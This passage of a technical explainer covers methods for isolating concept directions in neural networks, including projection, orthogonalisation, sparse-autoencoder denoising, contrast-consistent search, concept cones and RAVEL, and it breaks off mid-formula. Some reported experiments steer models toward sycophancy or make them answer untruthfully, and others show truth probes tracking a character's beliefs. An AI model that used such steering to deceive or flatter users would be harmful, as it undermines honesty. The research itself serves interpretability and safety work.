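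Shared setups also leave differences in vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested stories that express an emotion without naming it. In one story about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. These subjects often appear near the word "desperate". Averages of static word vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context, distinguished each of twelve emotions from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A vector from such stories may therefore partly detect words typical of the emotion. Matching vocabulary more closely would reduce this problem but require more data, since Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors stabilised more slowly when the two sides used similar words.

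### Subtracting a concept and projecting it out

If better examples aren't available, a researcher can change the vector itself. In the earlier two-neuron layer, French has the direction d₁ = (1, 0) and formality has d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Confounded examples gave the vector v = d₁ + 0.5 × d₂ = (1.3, 0.4).

A researcher who knows both the direction and the weight of formality can subtract 0.5 × d₂, which leaves d₁. Projection only needs the direction. It subtracts however much is necessary for the vector's score on formality to be zero:

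v′ = v − (v·d₂)d₂

Here v·d₂ = 1.1, so v′ = (1.3, 0.4) − 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). The two operations have different effects:

| Vector | Score for French | Score for formality | Formality added per unit of French when steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| After subtraction | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After projection | 0.64 | 0 | −0.6 |

Projection gives a multiple of the earlier reading vector, (1, −0.75), while subtraction gives the writing direction. Projecting out a confounding concept therefore may not prevent side effects when steering. In this example, steering with the projected vector makes the unwanted change in formality slightly larger and reverses its direction.

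Projection also removes the part of the French direction that lies along formality. If c is the cosine similarity between the two directions, the French direction's score on the projected vector, scaled to length 1, is √(1 − c²), compared with 1 on the French direction itself. The score is 0.8 for c = 0.6, 0.31 for c = 0.95 and 0.14 for c = 0.99. If activations contain equal random noise in every direction, projection at c = 0.99 makes the noise about seven times as large relative to the score.

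Projection enforces the equality constraint v·d₂ = 0 described earlier, so it has the same limits. It rules out only vectors that respond to formality, and it needs an accurate estimate of d₂.

### Removing variation found in neutral text

Neutral text can supply directions to project out even if nobody has named the confounding concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues used this approach in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), which describes vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't release their code, so van der Ben, Baur and colleagues reconstructed the method for two open models in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026).

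For each emotion, they averaged the activations over nine stories to get a vector u. They also took the average activation on each of 40 neutral stories and used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these averages varied most. They kept enough directions p₁, p₂, … to explain 50% of the variation and projected them all out:

v = u − (u·p₁)p₁ − (u·p₂)p₂ − …

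*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar procedure but first subtracts the average across all the emotions. This removes what the emotion stories have in common, such as being about people. The projection then removes differences that also occur among neutral stories, such as subject or style.

The researcher doesn't have to identify these differences, but the neutral stories must contain them. Forty stories can vary in at most 39 directions, and the 50% threshold keeps only some of those. The directions kept may not include a confounding concept that appears mainly in emotional stories, such as arrest or unemployment. If the neutral stories differ slightly in mood, the projection may also remove some of the emotion.

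van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of stories still mattered after the projection. The main direction along which the emotion vectors differed matched human ratings of pleasantness well, with correlations of up to 0.83. The next direction was supposed to match arousal. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.41 to 0.45 when the stories came from a Gemma model, but only 0.17 to 0.21 when they came from Apertus, the other model tested. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories contain clearer signs of arousal, so the gap needn't come from leftover confounding concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that projecting out neutral directions reduces confounding without eliminating it, and use paired stories for this reason.

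### Making correlated vectors orthogonal

Researchers who have vectors for several related concepts can adjust them together. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this in image models. In photographs of celebrities, neckties and moustaches often occur together, so their vectors point in similar directions. The researchers retrained the vectors to minimise

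error in fitting the examples + α × sum of squared cosine similarities between different vectors

A larger α makes the vectors closer to perpendicular. In one network, values from 0.0001 to 1 made them nearly perpendicular without reducing the average AUROC. Values above 1 reduced the average sharply, because the vectors no longer had to fit their examples. Detection of some concepts became less accurate even when the average did not fall. In another run on the same data, detection of "pale skin" improved most and detection of "young" declined most.

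Making vectors perpendicular works well when they overlap only because the examples mix the concepts. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but each vector also contains half of the other concept, giving (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If we turn both vectors away from each other by the same angle until they are perpendicular, they will point exactly along the two concept directions.

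If the network's own directions overlap, the same procedure damages correct vectors. The directions for French and formality in the two-neuron layer are about 53° apart. Turning each outwards by about 18° makes them perpendicular to each other, and the French vector becomes about (0.95, −0.32). Neither new vector is perpendicular to the other concept's writing direction, so the French vector still gives formality a score of 0.32. Steering with it now removes a third of a unit of formality for every unit of French.

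To test a case in which they knew how two concepts were linked in the dataset, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and to 0.5% of the others. They also placed a white box on half of the images with a timestamp and on 10% of those without one. They trained a network on these images to recognise blond hair, and it learned to treat the timestamp as evidence of blond hair. Removing the original timestamp vector from the network's activations made it somewhat more accurate on images with timestamps but much less accurate on ordinary ones. When they removed the orthogonal vector instead, the network performed well on both.

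Users of this method need labelled examples of every concept they want to separate. If they know which pairs of concepts are hard to separate, they can increase the penalty for those pairs, as Erogullari and colleagues did in the timestamp test. The penalty rules out sets of vectors that point in similar directions, even when those vectors are correct because their concepts overlap.

### Amplifying selected dictionary entries

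A dictionary offers another way to decide which parts of a vector to keep. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an existing sparse autoencoder to change the activations before they compute a vector:

1. Encode every positive and negative example as a list of dictionary entries.
2. Score each entry by the absolute difference between its average strength in the positives and in the negatives, divided by the sum of its variances in the two sets.
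3. Multiply the k highest-scoring entries by a factor m, and leave the others unchanged.
4. Decode the result, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct in the original activation.
5. Compute a difference in means or train a linear classifier on the new activations.

Although the researchers call this denoising, the method doesn't remove anything. For a difference in means, the result is

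new vector = old vector + (m − 1) × sum of (a⁺ − a⁻)w over the selected entries

where a⁺ and a⁻ are an entry's average strengths in the positives and negatives, and w is its dictionary direction. Suppose the selected entries account for half of the old vector and a perpendicular remainder of the same length accounts for the rest. With m = 20, the remainder becomes one twentieth as long as the selected part. The method therefore suppresses unselected concepts but doesn't rule them out completely.

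The method doesn't require any knowledge of the confounding concepts, but it can't tell them apart from the target. Suppose the target's entry has average strengths of 2 and 1 in the two sets, with a variance of 1 in each, so its score is 1/2 = 0.5. If a confounding entry has averages of 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.1 in each set, its score is 1/0.2 = 5, and the method would select it first. The score also depends on an entry's scale. Halving all its strengths halves the difference between the averages but quarters the variances, so the score doubles.

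Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts for each of six goals. The goals included sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), corrigibility (accepting changes by users) and myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards). The success rate is the percentage of answers with the desired behaviour with steering minus the percentage without it.

| Goal | Classifier | Denoised classifier | Difference in means | Denoised difference in means |
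|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Positive product reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

The researchers describe the gains as 4 to 16 percentage points, although the gain for corrigibility with a difference in means is only 2 points. With 50 prompts, gains of 4 to 16 points mean two to eight more successful answers. Gains were less consistent on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where seven of the 12 comparisons improved, four stayed the same and one got worse.

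The denoised vectors also had an advantage in tuning. For Llama, the researchers tried seven values of k and five of m, two parameters that the ordinary vectors don't have. If they chose the best combination using the test prompts, some of the gain would come from that choice.

Amplifying entries outside the selected group usually reduced the success rate, which supports the idea that the selected entries matter more for steering. But the evaluation measured only the desired behaviour and whether the answers stayed on topic, so a vector can succeed more often because it contains more of the target concept, even if it also contains a confounding one.

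### Splitting a vector and choosing its parts

Hiramatsu and colleagues divide one vector into several and then decide which to use, rather than cleaning up the original. As described earlier, they train a small autoencoder on differences between matched activations. Its 16 directions are the candidates. They call these basis vectors, although these needn't be independent.

To find out what a candidate represents, they steer the model with it and ask a judge model to describe how ten steered answers differ from the unsteered ones. Other judges decide whether the description is relevant to the positive examples. They then use the relevant candidates to steer answers to new instructions, and a judge scores from 0 to 2 how well each answer matches the description. Candidates that average above 1 go to a final vote, in which several judges see all the descriptions together and choose a set without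 duplicates. A candidate needs more than half the votes to be kept.

Across two datasets, two language models and two layers in each model, this left 36 of 128 candidates. Only one original vector did better than the selected ones on average in the earlier consistency test, and it was a vector for unsafe answers that already represented mostly cyberattacks. Hiramatsu and colleagues also compared text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, before and after steering. On the medical data, the selected vectors shifted the embeddings in a more consistent direction on average than the original vector. In an example from the safety data, different vectors produced clearly different shifts.

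As a control, the researchers put 16 randomly chosen difference vectors through the same filters in each of the eight settings. Only 13 of the 128 passed, and in one setting none did. In five of the other seven settings, the random vectors that passed were more consistent than the original vector, but in six of the seven they were less consistent than the autoencoder's. This suggests that the autoencoder helps mainly by supplying more usable candidates.

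Sparsity contributed less to consistency than one might expect. The researchers replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the difference vectors but does not make the codes sparse. After the same filtering, these directions had higher average consistency than the autoencoder's in five of the eight settings. But some directions from the medical data represented unrelated subjects such as climate change, so a consistent vector is not necessarily useful.

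The autoencoder had a clearer advantage for finer distinctions. In one setting with the safety data, increasing the number of candidate directions from 16 to 128 raised the number of selected vectors from 7 to 33 with the autoencoder, but only from 7 to 11 with singular value decomposition. The number of parts in a mixed vector therefore depends on how finely the autoencoder divides it. Repeating the main experiment with different random starting values gave broadly similar concepts but changed how many there were and how finely they were divided.

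Researchers can split a vector without knowing the confounding concepts in advance, but they or the judges have to recognise those concepts afterwards and reject the parts that represent them. Hiramatsu and colleagues have no human labels to check the judges' descriptions against. The judges could describe a direction that always introduces both disease and patients as a single concept, "medical cases", and whether it should count as one depends on what the user wants to detect or change.

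## When many vectors still satisfy the constraints

To order a contrastive pair, a researcher must know which member has the target concept, but sometimes nobody knows. For example, if a language model contains information that people lack, nobody can label the statements that depend on it as true or false. Researchers can instead replace the labels with logical conditions that the target must meet, hoping that few other concepts also meet them.

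### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns many yes-or-no questions into pairs of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true, but CCS uses no labels showing which. Because the texts also differ in their last word, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

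A linear probe then computes v·z + b for each text, where b is a constant, and converts the result into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

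The CCS conditions are weaker than contrastive constraints, which specify which member of each pair should score higher. CCS only requires the two scores to be far apart, so it doesn't determine which end of v means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate on the test data when they evaluated the method.

CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly across five language models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after correcting for bias towards one answer, and a classifier trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share.

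### Why arbitrary features pass

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this argument fails for the conditions CCS uses. Any yes-or-no property of the questions gives an optimal probe. For example, suppose h is 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and a probe is defined by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, even though the probe's output depends only on whether the question mentions an animal. For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to pick one text from each pair, and every one of them has a probe with zero loss.

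A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p with 1 − p for both texts in a pair reverses the probe's answer to that pair's question. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term remains 0.01, but the original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by using the squared minimum of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 in both cases. We can then reverse the answers to any set of questions without changing the corrected loss.

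The theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. But the earlier dimension counts imply that a linear probe in a layer with thousands of neurons can produce almost any pattern of answers to 100 questions with a loss close to zero. The pattern it learns depends on the training procedure and on which differences between the texts are largest.

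### Experiments with distracting features

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice by adding an irrelevant feature to pairs of texts made from film reviews. Both texts in a pair contained the same review, labelled positive in one and negative in the other. They appended "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. They then trained 50 CCS probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, varying only the probes' random starting values. The probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of them separated Banana from Shed perfectly.

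A more realistic version stated the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. A model further trained to follow instructions was less affected, but showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

Alice's opinion also affected the probes when the prompt only implied it. In a topic-classification task, worked examples showed that Alice dislikes capitalism and avoids the answer "company". Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla reproduced her wrong answers for texts about companies but did well on other topics. Two standard methods, clustering and principal component analysis, remained accurate on this task.

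The experiments show that the misled probes missed the sentiment, but they don't establish that the probes represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, when the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe could produce the same results by detecting whether the two sentiment labels, each "positive" or "negative", match.

### Pairs, variance and the consistency condition

The consistency condition also contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis can classify the pairs using only the direction along which their difference vectors vary most. In Burns and colleagues' comparison, this reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons (2023) with pointing out that the pairs and standard methods account for nearly all of CCS's accuracy. They also found that CCS and principal component analysis agreed on more answers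 than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the methods behave alike. Let x and y be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Both have an average of zero after the subtraction step, so

variance of (x − y) = average of x² + average of y² − 2 × average of xy

Principal component analysis maximises the average of (x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy, where x and y are the centred scores of the two texts. The squares are large when the scores are extreme, which resembles confidence, and the last term adds to the variance when x and y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The method therefore favours both properties without an explicit condition for either, so its success doesn't make them irrelevant. However, the two properties favour whichever difference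 between the texts is largest, which is truth only in some datasets.

Banana and Shed create a difference even though both texts in a pair end in the same word. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network also encodes combinations of features. Suppose it has a direction for "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed". In Banana pairs, the positive text has this combination and the negative one doesn't, while in Shed pairs the reverse holds. The difference vectors for the two words therefore have opposite signs along this direction, and a probe can use it to tell the words apart. Subtracting the averages over the whole dataset doesn't remove the direction, because the combination is present in half of the positive texts and half of the negative ones.

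Their remedy is to average the two activations in each pair, group pairs with similar averages, and subtract the averages within each group. If one group contains all the Banana pairs, every positive text in it has the combination, so the subtraction removes that combination. In the language model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS on the Banana–Shed task from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of principal component analysis from 0.51 to 0.81. A classifier trained with labels reached 0.94.

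The subtraction would also remove truth if every Banana pair contained a positive review, because the positive text would then be the true one in every pair of that group. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character. They couldn't reproduce the earlier results on the topic dataset, where both the original CCS and their version were highly accurate in three other models. How easily a character's opinion misleads a probe may therefore depend on the model.

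Supporters of CCS could accept that several features satisfy its constraints and hope to examine each one. Burns has suggested that there will be few truth-like features. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Adding more logical constraints may not rule these features out, since a consistent character's beliefs would satisfy those too.

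A few labels can rule out an accidental feature. A vector for Banana versus Shed orders a labelled pair correctly about half the time, so ten pairs with known answers would exclude both this vector and its reverse about 99.8% of the time. But labels can't exclude a vector that tracks the beliefs of a character who is right about every labelled question. Excluding it requires questions that the character gets wrong and people can answer correctly, and these are hardest to find where people know less than the model.

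### Vectors with the same effect on outputs

Another way to narrow the choice is to keep only vectors that change a model's output as intended. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, infinitely many vectors can pass this test. The proof treats the effect of steering as linear, which is reasonable for small changes. Adding αv to the activations then changes the output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J records how each output score responds to each neuron. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

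Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations z₁ and z₂, and later layers depend on them only through the sum z₁ + 2z₂. Adding (1, 0), (0, 0.5) or (3, −1) to the activations raises this sum by 1. The three vectors therefore have the same effect on every output, although they point in very different directions.

For a given prompt, a suitable v₀ exists if J's rank is lower than the number of neurons in the layer. However, J depends on the prompt, and the proof doesn't show that the same v₀ works for all prompts. The study estimates the size of the ignored space from activations, not from J. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most of the space would look unused regardless. Later layers may also respond to directions in which these activations didn't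 vary.

In the main experiment, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with this vector alone and with a random perpendicular vector added to it. Classifiers rated how strongly the answers to 100 new prompts showed the trait. Across ten random vectors per trait, the ratings with and without the random vector differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the study's threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

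The researchers also compared each difference in means with the first principal component of the same activations. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the ratings for the two vectors differed by no more than about 0.25 standard deviations. This is informative only where both vectors shift the trait, because two ineffective vectors would also get similar ratings. The agreement was weaker in a test across different kinds of prompt, where adding a perpendicular vector changed the ratings for truthfulness and agreeableness by up to about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this to noisy classifiers.

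Similar ratings also don't imply similar outputs. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the model's next-word scores by a distance of 43.7. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9, so the added vector clearly affected later layers. The study still treats the result as evidence of equivalence, because replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further, by 57.8. But replacement removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are perpendicular and about as large as those measured, the expected distance is √(43.7² + 40.9²) ≈ 59.9, so the larger distance isn't evidence that perpendicular vectors have unusually little effect. The experiments show that a trait rating isn't enough to identify the vector, but they leave open whether the full output could identify it.

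### Why sparse shifts can still be identifiable

This result does not contradict the theorem that sparse shift autoencoders recover concept directions under certain conditions, because the two rely on different evidence. The non-identifiability proof assumes researchers can observe a layer's activations, but it counts two steering vectors as equivalent when they produce the same outputs. The sparse shift theorem requires the learned directions to reconstruct the differences between activations.

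In the example above, suppose the network writes French along (1, 0), so pairs that differ only in French have difference vectors along (1, 0). The vector (3, −1) has the same effect on the output but can't rebuild these differences. When pairs differ in several concepts, vectors that mix concepts can also rebuild the differences. The cap on non-zero entries rules out these mixtures if the concepts change separately often enough. A concept direction can therefore be identifiable from activations even though it isn't identifiable from its effect on outputs.

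The non-identifiability study didn't test sparsity or independence constraints. Sparsity alone can give a unique answer that is wrong. Among all vectors that raise z₁ + 2z₂ by 1, (0, 0.5) has the smallest L1 norm, but the network writes French along (1, 0). The sparse shift theorem avoids this problem because it applies sparsity to the changes in many pairs rather than to the entries of one steering vector.

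### When one direction isn't enough

Some concepts can't be represented by a single vector. If a language model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a researcher might require each day to score higher than the day before, including Monday above Sunday. The seven differences between consecutive days add up to zero, so their scores on any vector also add up to zero and can't all be positive. If ties are allowed, the only solutions give every day the same score. Two directions are enough to give each day its own position.

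Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, describe a concept by several directions at once. A conceptor is a matrix that works as a filter on activations. It finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of example activations is spread, and keeps a fraction

σ / (σ + 1/α²)

of an activation's component along each one. Here σ is the average squared strength of the examples along that direction, and α controls how selective the filter is. With α = 10, the filter keeps 99% of a direction with σ = 1, 50% with σ = 0.01 and 1% with σ = 0.0001. Steering replaces an activation with its filtered version or blends the two.

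The researchers built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression from 100 pairs of sentences each, pooling both sides of every pair. In most layers of Gemma-2-2B, steering with conceptors raised an answer's score for the concept on 70 to 82% of prompts, compared with 50 to 62% for two kinds of added vector. The advantage was largest in layers where the examples varied in many directions, and the methods performed similarly where one direction accounted for most of the variation. These figures use the best settings for each layer on 50 prompts. On 500 new prompts, the advantage over the better vector was 12 percentage points for sentiment, but only 3 for political leaning and 4 for depression.

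Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues averaged the positive and negative sentences together and subtracted the average of random sentences, because they wanted to steer towards sentiment in general. The comparison therefore doesn't include the usual difference in means. If positive and negative sentences lie on opposite sides of neutral ones along the sentiment direction, that direction largely cancels out of the average, so the results don't show that conceptors beat a vector for positive sentiment.

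Conceptors produced fewer broken outputs, though this depended on how the researchers applied them. Blending caused overlong, usually repetitive answers in 13% of configurations, compared with 30% for the difference vector and 58% for adding the average activation. Replacing activations with their filtered versions was more effective than blending but caused such answers in 38%.

A subspace can describe more of a concept than a vector, but it can also contain more confounding concepts. The method doesn't subtract the pairs from each other, so subject, style and anything else that varies among the sentences can enter the conceptor. In Gemma-2-2B, the fractions kept along all directions added up to more than 196 for each concept, out of a maximum of 200 for 200 sentences, so the filter kept nearly every direction in which the examples varied. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues consider the additional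 stylistic and contextual information an advantage for steering, but it makes isolating one concept harder.

Combining conceptor filters can remove a known neighbouring concept. The filter for "not B" keeps the fraction of each direction that B's filter removes. If the filters for A and B each keep 90% of a shared direction, "A and not B" keeps only about 10% of it. The researchers tried this with abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose main directions overlapped considerably. On 300 multiple-choice questions, the filter for "abortion and not LGBTQ rights" raised the average probability of answers about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of answers about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. Like projection, this method requires someone to name the neighbouring concept and supply examples of it.

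### Cones of directions

A subspace contains the reverse of every vector in it, so it doesn't specify which direction strengthens the concept. A concept cone avoids this problem by including only the combinations of several perpendicular vectors that have non-negative weights. Every vector in the cone should strengthen the same concept. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced concept cones for refusal and found cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested.

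*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to simple factual statements that a model judged "Yes" or "No". Each cone was trained on three objectives. Adding a vector from the cone should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement, and removing the activations' component along that vector should make it answer "No" to a true one. Both changes should have little effect on responses to unrelated instructions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers that became untruthful after removal, averaged over random vectors from each cone.

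| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Larger models supported wider cones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the additional directions in smaller models begin to capture unrelated features. The cones show that many directions work, but they don't show that the task requires several, because a single direction was enough to change nearly every answer in all five models.

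A cone can appear even when later layers use only one direction. Suppose they use only the score r·z, where r has length 1. We can choose five mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 that each have a dot product of about 0.45 with r. Adding any of them, or any non-negative combination, raises the score, so all five pass a steering test. Removal is a stricter test because, if the activation lies along r, removing its component along one of the five vectors lowers the score by only a fifth. The high rates in the table are therefore better evidence for several directions than successful steering would be.

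The evidence that the directions represent truth is weaker. The correct answer was always "Yes" for a true statement and "No" for a false one, so a vector for answering "Yes" could satisfy the first two objectives just as well as a vector for truth could. Prompts that require "No" for true statements would separate the two.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) uses the same term for the set of all non-negative combinations of the directions in a dictionary, so each cone contains many concepts rather than many versions of one. Different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, so the paper uses human-labelled concepts as a partial check. A dictionary is more plausible if a few of its entries combine to reproduce the direction of a labelled concept.

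### Reserving a direction during training

All these methods look for a concept's direction in a network that has already been trained. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead choose the direction before training. "Sparse" here refers to the small number of labelled examples, not to a vector with few non-zero entries.

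They tested the idea on small autoencoders that compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into a unit activation vector z with four or five entries. For a few examples labelled "red", training adds a penalty of 1 − v·z, where v = (1, 0, 0, …) is the chosen direction. The penalty is zero when z points along v. Another term penalises pairs of almost identical activations, which spreads all the activations out. Each model had about 83 labelled examples among 96,064 training samples.

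The researchers then removed the component along v from the activations. In the selected four-dimensional model, the average squared error in reconstructing red rose from 0 to 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the network had produced grey. Lime, purple, black and white were unaffected.

Permanently deleting the first dimension was less selective, raising the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. The anchor had attracted red to one end of the axis but had not prevented the network from using the other end for cyan, the opposite colour, as in the earlier example of two concepts with opposite directions in one dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore added penalties that push all colours away from the axis early in training, before the anchor draws red back. Deleting the dimension in the resulting five-dimensional model raised the error for red by 0.34 and left cyan intact.

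The reported models were the most selective of the best candidates from 60 training runs. Across runs, temporary removal fairly reliably affected colours in proportion to their similarity to red, but the effects of permanent deletion varied more. The setting was also easy, because colours have only three underlying dimensions and the networks had at least four. In a language model with more concepts than dimensions, reserving a dimension for one concept would leave less room for the others, and the labels for that concept would be less clear than those for red.

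Anchoring also can't correct confounded labels. The researcher has to choose and label the concept before training, so the method can't find concepts that people don't yet have, such as those Schut and colleagues sought in AlphaZero.

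## Testing whether a vector carries one concept

The usual test of a vector, whichever method produced it, is whether it ranks new pairs correctly. A correct ranking shows that the vector detects the target concept, but not that it detects only that concept, because the new pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs and share their confounding concepts. The held-out and teaching tests of AlphaZero's concepts have the same weakness.

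### A table of off-target responses

Suppose a layer has three neurons and encodes French along (1, 0, 0), formality along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and finance along (0, 0, 1). For each of five vectors, the table gives the score differences on two kinds of pair, then the response to each concept. A response is the change in score when that concept alone rises by 1.

| Vector | Formal French minus casual English | Casual French minus formal English | French | Formality | Finance |
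|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reading vector (1, −0.75, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing direction (1, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Confounded difference in means (1.3, 0.4, 0) | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| French plus finance (1, −0.75, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Formality only (0, 1.25, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the held-out pairs all compare formal French with casual English, every vector gets a perfect score, including the one for formality alone. The confounded difference in means separates these pairs most widely, even if we scale all the vectors to the same length. If the pairs instead compare casual French with formal English, only the formality vector fails.

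The last three columns show the other mixtures. Per unit of French, the confounded vector responds to formality with a strength of 1.1/1.3 ≈ 0.85, and the writing direction responds with a strength of 0.6. A researcher can measure these responses with pairs in which the target stays the same, such as a formal and a casual version of one English text. But the table only covers the concepts someone thought to include, so without the finance column, the fourth vector would seem as free of other concepts as the first.

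A yes-or-no definition of mixing can miss these cases. Nicolson and colleagues define a vector as entangled with a second concept if every example of that concept scores higher than every counterexample. Formality affects the confounded vector's score almost as much as French does, but the vector doesn't meet this definition because it gives a casual French text 1.3 and a formal English one 1.1.

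### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Off-target responses show what a vector detects. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an intervention can isolate a concept, using entities with several known attributes. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

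Suppose a method produces a candidate feature for "continent", which may be one direction or several. The researchers prompt the language model Llama2-7B for the continent Paris is in, but replace the feature's value with its value for Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. They then make the same replacement in a prompt about the language people speak in Paris, where the answer should remain French.

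The cause score is the share of answers about the target attribute that change to the second entity's value. The isolation score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay correct. The table shows the average of the two scores, as a percentage, for entities and prompts absent from the training data.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
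| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Distributed alignment search with an isolation objective | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The comparison doesn't include a baseline for these scores. An intervention that did nothing would have a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 100, for an average of 50, so the sparse autoencoder did slightly worse on average than doing nothing.

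Distributed alignment search learns a set of perpendicular directions by training on the replacements. Its original objective rewards only changing the target attribute. Adding a reward for preserving the other attributes raised its score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new prompts, which is direct evidence that success on the target doesn't ensure isolation. The best features used about 4% of the layer's dimensions, or roughly 160 directions, so these results are weak evidence of how well a single vector could do.

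Country and language remained hard to separate even with the isolation objective, as did latitude and longitude. This may reflect how the model organises its knowledge. If Paris were in Japan, its continent and probably its language would be different too, but the test counts those changes as errors.

A clean detector can also fail this kind of test, because a good reading vector may be a poor writing direction. To replace only the component along v, we change an activation z to

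z + ((v·z′ − v·z) / (v·v)) v,

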